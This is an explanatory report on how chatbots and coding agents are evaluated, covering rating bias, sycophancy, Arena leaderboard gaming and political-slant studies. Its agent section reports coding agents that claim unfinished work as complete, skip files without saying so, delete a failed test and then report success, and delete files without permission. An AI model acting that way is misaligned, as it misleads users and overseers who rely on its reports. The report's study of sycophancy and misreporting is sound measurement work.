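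Strong flattery can lower ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged responses that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Warmth ratings generally peaked in the middle of the range, for supportive but balanced responses, and in most conditions fell once responses became sycophantic. The decline seemed smaller in some scenarios about relationships. Participants could also tell supportive responses from sycophantic ones.

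These results are consistent if people dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy being flattered. The model that Cheng and colleagues used for comparison took the side of the user's critics, while Naveed and Fain's ordinary model already agreed with people most of the time. If this explanation is right, a chatbot that gushes may get low ratings, but one that goes along with whatever the user believes won't. A chatbot that objects for good reason may also get low ratings.

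The subject of the conversation matters too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 to find those that could weaken people's own judgement or control over their lives. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried minimal risk, while about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed some potential for this harm. An approval score for the whole product therefore mostly reflects subjects in which the harm is rare. A company should at least calculate approval separately for personal advice.

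### When the user doesn't see the work

An agent is a chatbot that carries out a job with tools, for example by running commands, editing files or searching the web. In one week of 2026, agent sessions on Arena's site averaged about 16 tool uses, and a typical coding session produced around 1,000 lines of code. Most users won't read all of that, so they judge the agent by the visible result and its own report of what it did.

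Comparing two answers side by side is awkward for jobs this long, so in June 2026 Arena launched a ranking that works differently. It assigns a model to each session at random and records five signals. Three come from the user: whether they press approve or disapprove, whether their messages contain more praise than complaints, and whether they accept the agent's attempts to carry out corrections. The other two come from the computer: how many further commands the agent needs after one fails, and whether it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. For each signal, the score is

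net improvement = average result with this model − average result across all the models

If users approve 70% of one model's tasks and 62% of tasks across all the models, that model's net improvement is 8 percentage points. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, because if users chose the model, they would probably give their hardest tasks to the most expensive one and make it look worse than it is. Random assignment doesn't remove response bias, because a model still gains an advantage if more of its satisfied users press the button.

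The computer's signals don't depend on what users notice, but they are also imperfect. Arena counts the commands after an error until one runs without failing, so an agent could "recover" with a trivial command that fixes nothing. Arena revised its signals in November. By early December, Arena (2026) was ranking 76 models on an index of four signals, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was seventh on the index but fifth on task completion alone, so the choice of signals affects the order here too.

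Arena also noticed that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "Bluffing". Suppose two agents each finish 80% of their jobs, but one admits its failures and the other always claims success. Every user leaves a rating and approves if the job seems finished. If half of the users who get unfinished work from the second agent don't notice, the honest agent gets 80% approval and the bluffing one gets 90%.

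Such false reports can be common. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review sets of files and compared each agent's report with a record of the files it had opened. The agent skipped some of the files in two thirds of the runs, and in about four fifths of those, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with misleading reports as in runs where they opened every file.

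Serious cases appear to be much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The two figures measure different things, since Smyth and colleagues counted any undisclosed gap in a task that tempts agents to skip files, while Zhang counted only severe cases across all kinds of coding work. But even at 2%, some users will click thumbs up after an agent has severely misrepresented its success.

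Detecting these cases requires checking the record of what the agent did. For its Alignment Index, Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions and found that some agents deleted files without permission and some claimed to have made checks they never performed. Newer generations of models scored better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest. But in December, GPT-6.1 Sol was only tenth on Arena's agent ranking, which Arena bases largely on users' reactions. A buyer who wants an agent to report its work honestly should look at both the index and the ranking.

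### Getting better evidence from users

The simplest remedy for response bias is to choose answers at random and ask the people who received them for a rating. In the earlier example, about 680 ratings per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 85% satisfaction. If half the people respond, the company has to ask about 1,360 people per model, far fewer than the 10,000 answers that produced the wrong ranking.

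Some people will ignore the request, so the company should record the response rate for each model. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 people respond and 540 of them are satisfied. The satisfaction rate is 90% among those who replied, and between 54% and 94% for all 1,000, depending on what the other 400 thought. That range is wide, but much narrower than the one from voluntary clicks. The company can also use the survey to interpret those clicks. If satisfied users turn out to click a fifth as often as dissatisfied ones, it can correct its daily approval figures by that ratio, and repeat the survey whenever it changes the model or the buttons.

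Companies should ask users to give a reason with their rating. Choosing from a short list such as "wrong", "incomplete", "refused", "too long" and "didn't follow my instructions" takes one more click, and users can type any other reason in a text box. The company can then send the answers that users call wrong to a fact-checker, and decide for itself whether the refusals were right. It should also ask users why they liked an answer, because a thumbs up can mean "it was correct" or "it agreed with me".

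The company has to wait a week or a month to ask some questions, such as whether a contract clause held up or whether a talk with a sister went well. For agents, it can ask whether the code still works and whether anyone had to redo the job. Fewer people will answer a late request, and those with serious problems may be the most likely to respond, so it helps to decide in advance whom to contact and to send a reminder. Users can't report mistakes they never discover, so the company also needs to examine a random sample of sessions itself, including those in which nobody complained.

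A company that trains on thumbs needs a different kind of evidence to decide whether the new model is better, such as later outcomes, expert review or a direct check for sycophancy. Setting aside some users' thumbs for testing isn't enough, because those users probably like flattery as much as everyone else. Naveed and Fain used a sycophancy check that needs no users. They gave a model arguments, poems and mathematical work to assess, with and without the remark that the user really liked them. Leaving ties aside, the ordinary model's assessment was more positive with the remark 94.7% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the accuracy-first version. A model that ignored the remark would score about 50%. If approval and this figure both rise after an update, the company should hold the release until it knows how much of the new approval comes from flattery.

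## How model makers and organised voters can distort a ranking

A company can raise its place on a public ranking without building a better model. For example, it can enter many versions under codenames and release only the one that scores highest in visitors' votes.

### Picking the best of many versions

Suppose visitors like all of a company's versions equally. The measured scores will still vary by chance around the true value, with a standard deviation of s, and the company will pick a version whose score was high by luck. The newcomer in third place on Arena's September 2026 text ranking had a 95% interval of ±11 points after 2,906 votes, so s was about 5.6 points.

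| Equal versions tested | How far the best score is expected to exceed the true value | In Arena points, if s is 5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 3 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 9 |
| 27 | 2.0s | 11 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 13 |

Only 15 points separated first place from tenth in that ranking, so an 11-point bonus could lift a model past most of the leaders.

Testing the chosen version again and counting only the new votes removes the bonus from luck on average, because the second score is as likely to be too low as too high. Adding the new votes to the old ones only reduces the bonus. If a version was chosen after 3,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more, three fifths of the bonus remains on average.

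In practice, some versions really are better than others. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will score about 23 points above the average version. About 17 of those points will reflect a real preference among Arena's visitors, so collecting new votes won't remove them. The score is fair to people choosing a chatbot, as long as they get the version that won, but it misleads anyone who wants to know which company builds better models, because it compares the best of one company's 27 attempts with another company's only entry.

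### Private tests before Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this was happening on Arena. They combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared in few battles.

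"The Leaderboard Illusion" looked for private versions by collecting battles from January to March 2025 and asking the unnamed models who had made them. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the counts are approximate. The paper attributed 27 versions to Meta, all in March, just before Meta released its Llama 4 models. It attributed ten to Google and none to academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images.

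The researchers also simulated the benefit of testing many versions, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in a summary and about 50 points from twenty in the main text. LMArena, as Arena was then called, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is sound, because gaining 100 points from ten versions takes a standard deviation of about 65 points, and gaining 50 from twenty takes about 27. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of only about 6 points after 3,000 votes, so gains that large would have to come mainly from real differences between versions.

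LMArena ran its own simulation and found that luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 13 in the table. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, calls the differences negligible and adds that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. But the leading models are so close that 11 points is not negligible.

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues also entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena was right to reply that the two results agreed within the expected noise. But that doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097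 with nine models between them. A 38-point gap is slightly more than chance would usually produce, so visitors probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

### Who knew about private testing

Singh and colleagues describe private testing of many versions as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that any company could test as many versions as the system could handle. By LMArena's count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January, including image models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

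LMArena also said that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. The passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog that April allows companies to test unreleased models anonymously (Willison, 2024). But LMArena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that companies may test several versions, so the earlier rules had presumably left this unclear. A small laboratory could have known about anonymous testing without realising that a competitor might enter 27 versions.

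### Unequal battles and data

Private testing also gives companies data. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt Arena sends to it, while a company whose model is hosted elsewhere could request only 20% of the data involving that model. When Cohere ran three versions instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models had received 40.9% and that the researchers had left out models such as Llama. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since the paper counts Llama as open-weight, and its shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

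On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in about 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, so that visitors would enjoy the site. Its policy of May 2025 made a top-ten model three times as likely to appear as an ordinary one, and a new model five times as likely until it had 3,000 votes. These rules apply equally to every company, but they give more data to those that release strong models often.

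### What the data is worth

To estimate the value of this data, Singh and colleagues trained a small Cohere model three times, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, and had GPT-4o judge its answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
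|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the result does not measure gains on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. However, that correlation comes from models trained in the ordinary way and might be weaker for models trained on Arena's own prompts.

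The researchers interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned to do well on one test rather than gaining a general skill. But a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model has become better at answering open-ended requests, which training on Arena conversations might well improve. Having people judge the model's answers to open-ended prompts from another source would have better distinguished between the two explanations.

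Their evidence on repeated prompts is more direct. Of the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. A company that has one month's prompts therefore already has some of the prompts its models will be tested on the following month.

### Models that stopped appearing

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although only 47 models were officially listed as retired. Retirement affected 89% of open-source, 88% of open-weight and 80% of proprietary models, a fairly modest difference.

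Removing a model can change the order of those that remain if visitors' questions change over time. In one simulation, four models fought 1,000 battles mostly on one kind of task and then 1,000 mostly on another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D was removed halfway through, B's early wins still counted but B never faced D on the second task, so B ranked too high.

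Arena's prompts did change. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The simulation used extreme win rates, though, so it shows how removing models could distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted Arena's. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that the downloadable version was a different one. According to the data-labelling company Surge AI, the experimental version answered the question "what time is it?" with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis.

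LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also added the downloadable version to the site. According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LMArena".

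By 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that it was behind GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. The Decoder cautions that the gaps between models were often marginal, but a fall of thirty places probably reflects a real difference in how well visitors liked the two versions.

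The ranking measured the experimental version correctly, but readers took its score to describe a product they could use. New votes would not have exposed this problem, because visitors would have kept judging the experimental version and probably kept liking it. To prevent it, the operator has to check that the ranked model and the released one are the same.

### What has been settled since

The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, keeps the main claims, but its abstract no longer names the companies. It refers instead to "one provider" that tested 27 private versions before one of its models took second place. The conference's reviewers thought the work sound enough to publish, but neither they nor the researchers had LMArena's raw votes, so the real size of the advantage remains uncertain.

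On 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) confirmed in writing that every company may test several versions of a model. If a company tested more than ten in parallel, the released model's score would be marked "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. By April 2026, Arena was marking the score of any model that had been tested anonymously, however few versions its maker had tried. But the rule now requires "enough" fresh votes instead of a stated number, and it doesn't specify whether the final score excludes the old ones. Arena is able to exclude old votes. According to its changelog, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month.

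The April 2026 rules also address the Maverick problem. A company that wants a score before public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

Singh and colleagues asked for a limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and for the publication of every score. Arena's latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither. Companies may still test several versions, and Arena gives them the results privately. Readers are now better protected against lucky scores, but they still can't see how many versions a company tried to find its best one.

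Outsiders may also have less data to check the ranking with. In May 2025, LMArena promised that, starting in July, it would publish every vote behind the leaderboard. In its 2026 policies, it promises to publish only "a fraction" of the data.

### Organised and careless voting

Some voters may want a particular model to win, but battles are anonymous, so they first have to recognise it from its answers. Singh and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which researchers found that such manipulation was possible at low cost, though they didn't investigate it themselves. They add that Arena tells companies when a test begins and which codename it uses, which could make organised voting easier.

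The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough idea of the damage such votes could do. Suppose a new model has won half of its 3,000 decisive battles. Another 100 votes in its favour would raise its win rate to 51.6% and its score by about 11 points. The same 100 votes would add only about 1 point to the score of a model with 27,000 votes. An operator should therefore watch new models most closely.

Random pairing slows this kind of manipulation. If the model appears in 2% of battles, its supporters need about 5,000 battles to cast those 100 votes. That much activity is easier to notice, and the operator can limit it by capping daily votes from each internet address. LMArena had such a cap in 2025, along with tests to block automated voting, a filter for prompts that many people repeat, and a delay before publication to let staff deal with irregularities. It was also planning optional logins and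 further statistical checks.

A statistical check compares one person's votes with everybody else's. If most visitors split evenly between two models and one visitor picks the same model twenty times out of twenty, the odds of doing so by chance are about one in a million. That visitor may still have an honest, consistent but unusual preference, so reviewing such votes is safer than deleting them automatically. Someone who favours one model only occasionally and otherwise votes normally is harder to catch.

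The other defences also have drawbacks. Logins make it harder for one person to vote under many names, but they put off people who want to try a chatbot quickly. A cap on votes per IP address can block honest voters in a school where everyone shares a connection.

Careless voting can narrow the gaps between models. If half of all voters chose at random and the rest preferred model A to model B 64% of the time, A would win 57% of votes and its lead would shrink from 100 points to 49. Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about what one would expect if every vote were cast at random. Arena's own checks found much more agreement between voters and experts. Surge competes with Arena for laboratories' money, and Surge's result would depend heavily on which votes it examined.

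### When the ranked companies pay

The laboratories that Arena ranks are also its customers. In March, TechCrunch's *Equity podcast* (2026) discussed how Arena's founders could keep the ranking neutral when the ranked companies were also backers of Arena.

The usual reply is that Arena would ruin its business by selling places in its ranking. According to Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, laboratories pay for private tests because they trust the method, and any doubt about the public ranking could drive away both visitors and customers. This is a good reason to think Arena wouldn't invent a score for a client, since the loss would be large and thousands of people who use the models would question the result.

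The argument is weaker for decisions that few people notice, such as how many private versions a company may test. Arena's revenue depends on how much evaluation customers order, so a strict limit on private tests would probably reduce it. The present rule lets a rich laboratory test more versions than a poor one, so the ranking can favour the companies that spend the most even if everyone acts honestly.

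Concern for its reputation can restrain an operator only if outsiders have a chance of catching any misconduct. This is a strong reason to publish all the votes, which can be done without publishing anyone's conversations.

### What a trustworthy ranking discloses

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for a footnote on each leading model that gives the number of versions its maker tested and the scores of those it didn't release. A buyer or journalist can reasonably expect the operator to publish that and the following:

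- The exact version and settings of each ranked model, and where the public can use the same one.
- The number of votes cast before and after release, and the score based only on the later ones.
- The share of battles each model took part in, and the rule that decided it.
- A list of retired models, with the date and reason for each.
- The data each company received from the site, including data from private tests.
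- Every vote that counts towards the ranking, with the code that turns the votes into scores.
- The number of votes discarded as suspicious, and how the ranking would look with them included.
- The companies that pay the operator or invest in it, and what the paying customers receive.
- A dated record of changes to the method, with the ranking before and after each change.

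## Asking users to judge the political slant of answers

Even an arena that discloses everything about its ranking can't show which way a chatbot's political answers lean, because voters only say which answer they prefer. Suppose one answer argues for abolishing the death penalty, another argues for keeping it, and everyone votes for the answer they agree with. If 70% of voters want abolition, the first answer leads by 147 Arena points, and if voters are evenly divided, the answers tie. In both cases, the result doesn't show that both answers are one-sided.

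Real voters also reward answers for being clear or thorough, so a vote mixes agreement with quality. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have the same weakness. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, quoted in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, call a like "a useful signal" but note that it doesn't show whether the user was reacting to slant. Slant may also have little effect on an overall ranking, since in HUMAINE, supporters of different parties ranked chatbots much alike in everyday conversation.

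### Asking about slant directly

For a study released in May 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall therefore asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that the researchers also asked respondents what else they would ask a chatbot, and added some of their suggestions to the study.

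The questions named both options. One asked whether the United States should enact additional tariffs or not, and another asked whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay the same (Shibu, 2025, *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*). The models had to write at a ninth-grade level and avoid the first person (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The ban on the first person makes it harder for a chatbot to avoid a question by saying it has no political opinions.

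Respondents compared unnamed models' answers to the same question. Grimmer told Fox Business that respondents picked the more biased answer, or said that both or neither were biased, and then said which way the bias leaned. An answer's perceived slant is the political direction that raters see in it.

Judging an answer's slant is a different task from voting for the better answer. Someone who wants to abolish the death penalty can prefer the answer that agrees with them and still report that it leans left. Reports of left-wing slant are especially informative when they come from Democrats, because many of them presumably agree with the answer. The "both" and "neither" options also matter, because if respondents could only pick the more biased answer, a model might look neutral just because the models it was compared with were more biased.

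The researchers scored each model by averaging respondents' assessments. They collected 180,126 assessments, 18 per respondent, for an average of at least 250 for each model on each question. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* offers the data for download, so others can check the averages.

### What respondents saw in May 2025

Respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models' answers. On the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because it would promote fairness and show that human life is always valuable. Its answer didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder, and respondents judged the answer left-leaning.

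Fox Business gives the results for the models at the two extremes:

| Model, as rated in the May 2025 study | Average slant (negative means towards Democrats) | Topics leaning left | Topics with no slant | Topics leaning right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | −0.17 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental version | −0.02 | 6 | 21 | 3 |

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also single out a widely used model that leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics.

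If we count a Democratic slant as −1, no slant as 0 and a Republican slant as +1, an average of −0.17 for o3 means that verdicts of a Democratic slant outnumber verdicts of a Republican slant by 17 in every 100. That could mean 17 verdicts of a Democratic slant and 83 of no slant, or 45 of a Democratic slant, 28 of a Republican slant and 27 of no slant. In the first case most people find the answers neutral, and in the second most people find them biased but disagree about the direction. An evaluator should publish all three percentages, because both cases give the same average.

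With 250 verdicts on a topic, the average could easily be off by 0.05 to 0.1, so Gemini could have a small slant that the study didn't detect on some of the 21 topics counted as "no slant".

The researchers also grouped the models by company. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second among both Democrats and Republicans. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Some of these slants must have been very small, because the average ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The agreement between the parties is good evidence that Republicans' suspicions alone did not produce the result, but it doesn't establish how large the slant is, because the parties differed on its size.

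### Telling a model to be neutral

The researchers then told models to take a neutral stance and asked people to judge the new answers. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus and states remained divided. The neutral answers more often contained words like "balance", "complex" and "sides".

Respondents saw less slant in the neutral answers, rated them higher in quality, and said they trusted them more and would be more likely to use the model. According to the Polarization Research Lab, the perceived slant fell most among Republicans, whose reported interest in using the models rose modestly. People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, so actual use could increase even less.

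Westwood, Grimmer and Hall attribute the improvement to the more ambivalent language. If they are right, a company might reduce perceived slant by adding "this is a complex issue" to an answer that still gives only one side's arguments. An evaluator can test for this by changing one cue at a time, as with planted factual errors. One group of raters sees a one-sided answer, a second the same answer with hedging words, and a third an answer that adds the other side's arguments. If the second group sees nearly as little slant as the third, the ratings mostly reflect tone.

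### Later rounds and newer models

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall (2025) reports a second round that covered the major models released by late summer 2025. Respondents rated Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most left-leaning, although Musk has promised to make it politically neutral. Gemini was the only major model they did not find noticeably left-leaning. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and Independents did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five models for which ratings were broken down by party.

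Hall also compared the quality ratings of answers that people had judged to be slanted or unslanted. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than other people did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted ones. But Democrats, Republicans and Independents all rated unslanted answers much higher. Hall concludes that Americans, on the whole, want neutral answers on contentious issues rather than ones that echo their own views.

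*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models and found slightly different results. It asked 7,434 Americans for their position on an issue, such as whether abortion should be legal, and then how much they approved of a chatbot's answer. Each person judged one answer on each of four of the study's 20 issues. The researchers adapted the prompts from Reddit posts, some calm and some angry. They converted approval to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged it separately for each side of the issue.

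| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, ordinary answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
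| GPT-5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, told to write a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People's approval was highest for answers that took their own side, but only about 0.06 higher than for the balanced answer. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that agreed with them.

The two findings may differ because the researchers sorted the answers differently. Stray and colleagues told a model which side to take, while Hall sorted answers by the slant people saw in them. People may not notice a slant they agree with, so Hall's unslanted group could include some one-sided answers that were rated highly. People may also call an answer biased because they dislike it for other reasons. Stray and colleagues found that ratings of approval, bias and fairness were strongly correlated, so asking about slant directly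 only partly separates it from approval.

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer by approval instead of perceived slant. They first discard any answer if another one is more popular with one side and at least as popular with the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap,

|approval from one side − approval from the other side|

The balanced answer met this definition on 12 of the 20 issues, and Grok's ordinary answer met it on none. Grok's average gap was as small as the balanced answer's, but both sides liked its answers less. Some of its gaps on individual issues were larger, but they offset each other in the average because liberals liked its answers more on issues such as abortion and conservatives liked them more on issues such as deportation. The two definitions differ most clearly on refusals, which may have no perceived slant and still please nobody.

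In June 2026, Schaul tested newer models for the Washington Post using questions from the original study, but a reporter scored the answers. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

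The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space for context, and Google and OpenAI said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. People can also dispute what counts as left-leaning. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* argues that scepticism about tariffs isn't left-wing, since most Republicans shared it before Donald Trump. A panel avoids relying on one reporter's classification, but its members may also disagree about whether that scepticism is left-wing.

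The order of the models depends on the date and the method:

| When | Who judged | Strongest left lean | Closest to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 10,007 Americans, on slant | OpenAI's o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Late summer 2025 | American survey respondents, on slant | Grok | Gemini |
| May 2026 | 7,434 Americans, on approval | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.1, by average gap |
| June 2026 | One reporter, on arguments included | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

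These dates are when the results appeared, except for the second round. All of these models now have newer successors, so none of the four rankings is a guide to current chatbots. Gemini repeatedly placed near neutral, which may reflect a lasting choice by Google, but a buyer still needs to test the current version.

### Tests that a model grades

A survey of 10,000 people is too expensive to repeat regularly, as Harrison notes, yet companies change their models every few months. These companies also have a commercial reason to check for bias, because in July 2025 the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. Late that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test in which a model judges the answers.

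| | Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, May 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 30 questions | About 500, with five on each of 100 topics | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics |
| Judge | American survey respondents | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| What counts as bias | A political direction that people see | Five faults in an answer | Unequal treatment of opposing requests |

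OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) varies how political the user sounds. On immigration, the prompts range from a calm question about the role of the border to a claim that the country is being invaded. The grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, based on whether it dismisses the user's view, inflames it, presents a political opinion as the model's own, covers one side more fully than the other, or refuses without good reason.

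The highest bias score was 0.138, for o3, the model in which respondents had seen the strongest slant in May. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was greatest on emotionally charged prompts, especially strongly liberal ones. The human raters in the study by Stray and colleagues also approved less of answers to charged prompts, so these prompts were harder to answer well by both the raters' and the grader's standards.

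OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a thousand were political, for example, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones. A rate for political answers alone would be more useful.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it gets a low score for even-handedness. A grader separately records whether answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

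| Model, November 2025 | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Grok came second in Anthropic's test, only months after survey respondents had rated it the most left-leaning of the major models. Both results can be right, because a chatbot may write equally good essays for either side on request and still favour the left when someone asks whether to raise the minimum wage. Anthropic's test mostly measures how well a chatbot serves users who already have a position, while the survey measures how it answers open questions.

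Model graders make tests on this scale practical. Testing six models on 1,350 pairs requires 8,100 judgements, which would take people 540 hours at four minutes each. At HUMAINE's rate of £9 an hour, this would cost about £4,900 for one opinion on each pair, or £49,000 for ten. A large company could afford this before a major release, but not every time it adjusts a model in training.

### Whether model judges see what people see

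Hall praises both tests as serious and thoughtful, but he objects to companies using their own models as judges. A model may not detect a bias it shares, much as partisans rarely think themselves biased. He adds that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade themselves, even if the grades are right. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta and to the investment firm a16z crypto, on matters unrelated to this research. The study included Meta's models, though respondents placed them in the middle of the range.

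Anthropic's grader scored two competitors above both Claude models, which is some evidence against simple favouritism. Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as a grader, and it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar comparison. The model graders were therefore more consistent than the people, but two models can agree because they both miss the same things.

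The choice of grader mattered most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how a grader treats such answers. Anthropic has published its prompts and code, so outsiders can change the grading rule and run the test again. Stray and colleagues call the companies' tests proprietary, but Anthropic's isn't.

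Hall's other objection is that models' ratings of political bias often differ from the public's. In the May 2025 study, models could write more neutral answers when told to, but they were poor at predicting which answers people would find biased. Two newer studies compared model judges with small groups of people and found moderate agreement:

- In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three people and three model judges rated the slant of 100 answers on a seven-point scale. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.63, so the models' ratings accounted for about 39% of the variation in the people's. The researchers had deliberately chosen a type of answer on which the model judges disagreed most with one another.
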